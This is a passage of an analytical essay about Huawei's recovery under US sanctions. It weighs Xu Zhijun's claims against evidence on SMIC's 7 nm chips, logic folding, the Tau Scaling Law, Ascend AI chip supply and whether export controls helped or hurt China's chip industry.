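Outside observers were more cautious. TechNode's *Huawei declares return to normal operations in 2023 despite ongoing restrictions* (2023) noted that growth in newer businesses, such as cloud and digital power, which sells energy equipment, did not yet make up for losses from the sanctions. The Wire China's *Huawei Hunting* (2023) contrasted Xu's optimism with the "death spiral" that analysts had predicted in 2020, but said that US sanctions posed a new threat to the company's existence.

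People disagree partly because they measure recovery differently. Xu and Meng judged it by whether Huawei could keep operating, meet its own forecasts and pay for its plans. When a reporter asked Meng how the company's finances could be stable after such a fall in profit, she pointed to loyal customers and 176.3 billion yuan in net cash, and added, "We continue to exist". By this standard Huawei was never close to failure. Its cash and short-term investments were about 373 billion yuan at the end of 2022, slightly more than at the end of 2019, although it had also borrowed more.

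The sceptics compared Huawei with its position before the sanctions, or with what it might have become without them. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) noted that growth had slowed from 22.4 to 2.2 per cent and that revenue was still below the 2020 record. The gap is only about 1 per cent, and profit and cash flow were higher in 2025 than in 2020. But revenue had grown by 19 per cent in 2019, and five years without a new record are a heavy loss compared with that trend. Huawei could hardly have kept growing so fast, though, and would have lost some sales to competitors anyway.

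The recovery has also come largely from China, which supplied 89 per cent of the growth in revenue between 2022 and 2025. China's share of total revenue rose from 63 to 70 per cent over the same period. In March 2020, Xu said of Huawei's devices, "We're aiming for the global market." The consumer business still earned 29 per cent less in 2025 than in 2020, partly because it no longer included Honor.

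Huawei's dependence on China may also have made survival easier than Xu suggests when he credits research, stockpiles and new products. IEEE ComSoc reported that a local official in Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the company "must survive" and called this "a national mission". Huawei's published results do not show how much of its Chinese revenue came from customers who shared that view and how much came from customers who preferred its products.

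## What Xu said about the damage to Huawei's chip supply

In March 2020 Xu said that if Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, it could buy chips from Samsung, MediaTek and Spreadtrum. He also expected new suppliers to emerge in China. According to Huawei's transcript, he said that many Chinese chip companies would grow and that Huawei could build its products with their chips.

The August 2020 rule closed most of these routes. Samsung's factories use American machines, as do the foundries that supply MediaTek and Spreadtrum, so all three companies needed a US licence to sell to Huawei.

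### A chip designer without a factory

By April 2021 Xu no longer named any alternatives. When a questioner from DBS Bank asked at the analyst summit how HiSilicon would make a profit without advanced processes, Xu answered that no company could manufacture the chips HiSilicon designed. Huawei did not expect HiSilicon to earn a profit, so it would keep paying for the unit as long as it could afford to. The engineers could do research and prepare for the future, according to the Huawei event transcript.

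In *Huawei under no 'illusion' about US lifting sanctions*, Chen thought Huawei's future looked bleak without American chip technology. In hindsight, keeping its chip design team was one of Huawei's most important decisions, because moving from TSMC to a Chinese foundry would need experienced designers to adapt its chips to the new factory's process.

"No company" was probably too sweeping, though. Zhu (2026) reports in *韬定律，终于亮剑了* that He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, later wrote that Huawei had brought 381 chips into mass production between 2020 and 2026. That total does not separate advanced processors, which Xu most likely had in mind, from simple chips that older factories could make.

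Xu hoped that Chinese demand for chips, which he put at 400 billion dollars a year, would attract new suppliers. That figure is close to total world chip sales in 2020, about 440 billion dollars, so it presumably includes chips that factories in China put into phones and computers for export. Many of those products belong to foreign brands, which had little reason to avoid American technology. The demand Xu was counting on was therefore much smaller than 400 billion dollars.

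Suppliers of advanced chips that complied with US rules did not emerge on a large scale. To supply Huawei legally, an advanced foundry needed either a US licence or a production line without American equipment. SMIC, which eventually made Huawei's advanced chips, was itself on the Entity List and used American machines. There is no public sign that it had a licence for this work.

### Phones without 5G

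At the March 2023 briefing, a reporter from the South China Morning Post asked when Huawei would sell 5G phones again. Xu said that the phone business had suffered most from the sanctions. Huawei had once been second in the world, or first according to his colleague Richard Yu. Now it was among the "others" in market rankings. The US Commerce Department granted licences only for 4G phone chips, so Huawei could make only 4G phones. Some customers still bought them for their cameras and folding screens. Xu said that Huawei might need Washington's approval to offer a 5G phone.

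Xu also played down a reported breakthrough in EDA tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above. When a Reuters reporter asked about it, Xu said that Huawei had developed the tools with partners and that they meant "very little" for its own business, according to the transcript of the *Huawei 2022 Annual Report Press Conference*. He said their value was in giving Chinese chip designers a domestic option.

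The press gave the news more weight than Xu did. Ma (2023), in *Huawei confident in comeback*, called the tools a crucial breakthrough and quoted Xu as saying that "any domestic semiconductor enterprise" could use them. Both accounts can be true, because Huawei could be free to use the tools and still gain little from them. Xu didn't explain why the tools mattered so little to Huawei. One likely reason is that its phone processors needed processes finer than 14 nanometres. Another is that its main difficulty was getting chips made, which design software could not solve.

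In the same answer, Xu made his best-known prediction. He said China's chip industry would not "sit idly by" and that he believed it would be "reborn" under the sanctions and become strong and self-reliant. He gave no date and did not say how strong it would have to be. An industry can become self-reliant while its products stay well behind the world's best, so strength and self-reliance need to be tested separately.

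### The Mate 60 and its chip

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023. The phone reached 5G speeds with a HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on a 7 nm process.

A new phone processor takes far longer than five months to develop, so the work must have been well advanced when Xu told reporters about the missing 5G licences. Taken literally, his answer concerned only chips that suppliers could sell to Huawei under licence, but it left the impression that Huawei had no other way to make a 5G phone. His remarks on chip supply are therefore better evidence of what Huawei wanted to disclose than of what it could do. The company remained secretive afterwards, and nearly three years later Ifeng Technology's *韬定律* (2026) still described the making of the Kirin 9000S as a black box.

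The chip supports both parts of Xu's view. It showed that a Chinese foundry could replace TSMC for Huawei's most important product, but it was also a step backwards, because TSMC had used a 5 nm process to make the Kirin 9000 for Huawei's Mate 40 in 2020.

SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that leading foundries use to print the smallest features, because China cannot buy them from the Dutch company ASML. A foundry with older machines can print one layer of a chip in several passes, each adding part of the pattern. This method made 7 nm production possible in China, but it raises costs and lowers yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, as Tencent Technology's *华为“爆改”5nm芯片* (2026) explains. Extra passes also take up machine time, so the same factory produces fewer wafers.

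SMIC was slow to move to its next process. Huawei's MateBook Fold laptop was rumoured in 2025 to contain a 5 nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Fold Uses Kirin X90 Built on SMIC’s 7nm (N+2) Node* found that SMIC had made it with the same generation of process as the Mate 60 chip. At the end of that year, a Huawei phone used a chip made with N+3, a denser SMIC process that still fell short of TSMC's 5 nm process.

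At the Huawei Connect conference in September 2024, Xu said that Chinese chip manufacturing would lag behind for a considerable time because of US sanctions, which he did not expect Washington to lift soon. He said Huawei would therefore design its AI systems around the manufacturing processes available to it, and make up for weaker chips with better connections between them.

### Thanking the United States

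In May 2026, He Tingbo presented a plan for making better chips without EUV machines. She called it the Tau Scaling Law, after the Greek letter engineers use for a time constant. Chip makers have traditionally improved their products by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, but Huawei wanted to focus on reducing the time signals take to travel through a chip or a whole computer.

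Huawei's main technique for phone chips is logic folding. Engineers divide a single chip's circuits between two layers of silicon and bond the layers, so that signals can take short vertical connections instead of long wires across the surface. Other companies already stack finished chips. Xu compared stacking to putting one sheet of paper on another, and Huawei's method to folding a single sheet, according to CGTN (2026).

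When an interviewer asked how Huawei had come up with the technique, Xu thanked the United States. Without American pressure, he said, "we wouldn't have done something like this". He was also grateful to Washington for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow". This wording is from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, which took it from the website Huawei Central.

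The remark probably comes from one of two interviews with the Chinese chip publications Jiwei and SemiInsights that appeared on 31 May. Huawei confirmed to CGTN that both interviews were genuine, but CGTN's account does not include the thanks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*, repeated the remark a few days later. Its original tone is therefore uncertain, and the thanks may well have been ironic.

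He Tingbo was more careful about the cause. According to Zhu, she answered "not necessarily" when asked whether Huawei would have chosen this path if it could still get the best EUV machines. In her view, losing the choice made Huawei face a problem ten years early that every chip maker would eventually meet. Her answer supports Xu's claim that the sanctions changed the direction of Huawei's research, but it doesn't show that the new direction is better.

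### What logic folding has achieved

The first phone with a folded chip, the Mate XT 2, came out in September 2026 with the Kirin 9050 Pro. By Huawei's own measurements, folding raised transistor density by 55 per cent and cut power use by 41 per cent at the same performance, on an unchanged manufacturing process, according to ZeR0's (2026) translation of He Tingbo's paper in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*. The first version of the paper had described the 41 per cent as a gain in efficiency, which is a different quantity. The second version corrected this and added the test conditions.

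Critics mostly accept that the technique works but dispute that it is new. Yang Xuezhi, a former Huawei engineer, called it good engineering based on methods the whole industry uses. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said TSMC had had the technology for ten years. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, also saw little new in it.

Huawei responds that the layers in its stacked chips are much more closely connected. Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, said that conventional stacked chips have tens or hundreds of thousands of links between layers, while Huawei's have 5 to 10 million. Huawei's links are about 1.5 micrometres apart, and Ifeng Technology notes that TSMC's public plans reach only 4.5 micrometres by 2029. If the comparison is fair, Huawei leads in one part of chip packaging but remains behind in making transistors.

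Huawei expects folded chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. That would be remarkable because Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports an industry consensus that mass production at 5 nm and below requires EUV machines. He Tingbo promised equal density, but Caixin Global's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) describes the target as matching the performance of 1.4 nm chips.

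Andrew Kahng, a chip design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks Huawei has a credible path to the target. He also says "equivalent" refers to particular comparisons and does not mean Huawei's chips will match 1.4 nm chips on every measure, according to Huxiu's *华为发布"韬定律" 预计2031年实现等效1.4纳米芯片晶体管密度* (2026). Xu was also cautious, saying Huawei had only taken the first step.

Xu told Jiwei that companies could use folding to make chips more cheaply with 7 nm technology, and asked why they wouldn't. Designing a chip for the newest processes is expensive, but a folded chip needs two layers of silicon, and a fault in either layer or in the bond between them can ruin it. Whether folding saves money therefore depends heavily on yield, for which there are no reliable independent figures.

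### AI chips

Huawei's Ascend AI processors are harder for Chinese manufacturers to supply than its phone chips. They are larger, so each one is more likely to contain a defect, and a single data centre may need many thousands of them.

Xu discussed chip supply with reporters during Huawei's 2026 conference in Shanghai. He said customers wanted far more Ascend chips than Huawei could supply, and that the company was selling as many as it could produce. He expected world supply and demand to balance in about 2029 and thought China might take a little longer, according to Yicai's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026).

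Xu blamed the shortage on a surge in AI that no country's industry had prepared for. That is partly true, since memory chips and optical parts were scarce worldwide. But Huawei has to rely on what Chinese factories can make, while foreign AI chip designers can use TSMC. According to Jiemian's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, Xu believes China's process technology still limits Huawei's individual chips.

Huawei tries to overcome this limit by connecting large groups of Ascend processors so closely that they can work as one computer. Xu said that Nvidia's equipment moves 1.8 terabytes of data per second within a cabinet but only 0.2 between cabinets, while Huawei's connections between cabinets reach 0.8. A cluster of 256,000 Ascend processors was already being installed and tested. This approach can make up for slower chips, but it uses more electricity and needs more chips, which makes limited factory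 output a bigger problem.

Xu said Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 systems with 384 Ascend 910C processors each, which gives a rough output estimate of at least 384,000 processors. That is a large number for a company that had no manufacturer for its advanced chips in 2021. Not all of this output counts as Chinese manufacturing, because teardowns in 2024 and 2025 found silicon made by TSMC inside Ascend chips. Huawei had obtained that silicon indirectly, despite the sanctions.

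Sales are also an unreliable guide to quality. Xu thought, from the data Huawei could collect, that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, although he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. DW reported that Huang put that share at 50 per cent in May 2025, down from almost 95 per cent about four years earlier. Tom's Hardware later put it at zero. But the US restricted Nvidia's sales, and China then told its companies to buy domestic chips and blocked some Nvidia models at the border. Many of those companies still wanted Nvidia's products, so Ascend's lead shows that Huawei can supply a usable alternative but not that customers prefer it.

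### Did the sanctions help or hurt?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the US chipmaker Nvidia, reaches the same conclusion as Xu. He called the controls on AI chips a failure because they pushed Chinese companies towards local technology. Both men have a commercial interest in this argument, since the controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales and Huawei wants them to look futile.

There is a good economic reason to think they are at least partly right. Before 2020 Huawei gave its most advanced orders to TSMC, so Chinese foundries had little chance to learn from them. The sanctions redirected those orders to SMIC and gave Chinese chip makers a reason to try domestic machines they would once have rejected as inferior. Michigan Public's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025) describes how toolmakers such as the state-backed SiCarrier have benefited. According to American Affairs,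 Huawei is now at the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies in the chip supply chain, with about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography.

Beijing set the goal of building its own chip industry in its Made in China 2025 plan, years before the sanctions, and DW says the later US controls led it to speed up. If Xu meant by his thanks that the industry would not have grown without the sanctions, he gave Washington too much credit. The number of companies involved also reflects effort, and is little evidence of how well their machines work.

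The evidence that the controls hold China back is stronger, because outsiders can take a chip apart and see how it was made. TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018, about five years before SMIC's chip appeared in the Mate 60. By the end of 2025 TSMC was producing 2 nm chips, while SMIC's best process was still behind the one TSMC had introduced in 2020, so on this measure the gap has not narrowed. Huawei accepts in its own paper that companies without the best lithography machines reached the limits of shrinking transistors sooner and were hit harder by them.

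The Taiwanese government's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) describes Taiwan as extending its lead in advanced processes. Taiwan has an obvious interest in saying so, but Gu (2026), in *一个参与创办中芯国际的人，重新审视中国AI造芯热*, also discussed with SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng why TSMC's competitors are falling further behind. Sanctions may not explain all of that trend, since Samsung and Intel can buy EUV machines and have also struggled to keep up with TSMC.

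The two views are compatible because the sanctions both left Huawei with worse chips than TSMC would have made for it and gave Chinese suppliers business they would not otherwise have had. Figures for yield and cost would show how far the second effect makes up for the first. Being a generation or two behind matters less if SMIC can make advanced chips cheaply and in large numbers. But if most of its chips fail and state support covers the losses, the recovery is much weaker than Huawei's sales suggest.

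Xu has come to judge the chip industry mainly by whether China can get chips at all. In 2026 he told reporters that China could not depend on sellers who might supply a chip one day and refuse the next. He was willing to accept somewhat less advanced chips in return for a secure supply. He had predicted the industry's rebirth three and a half years earlier, but he still spoke of complete self-reliance as something that would become real "one day".
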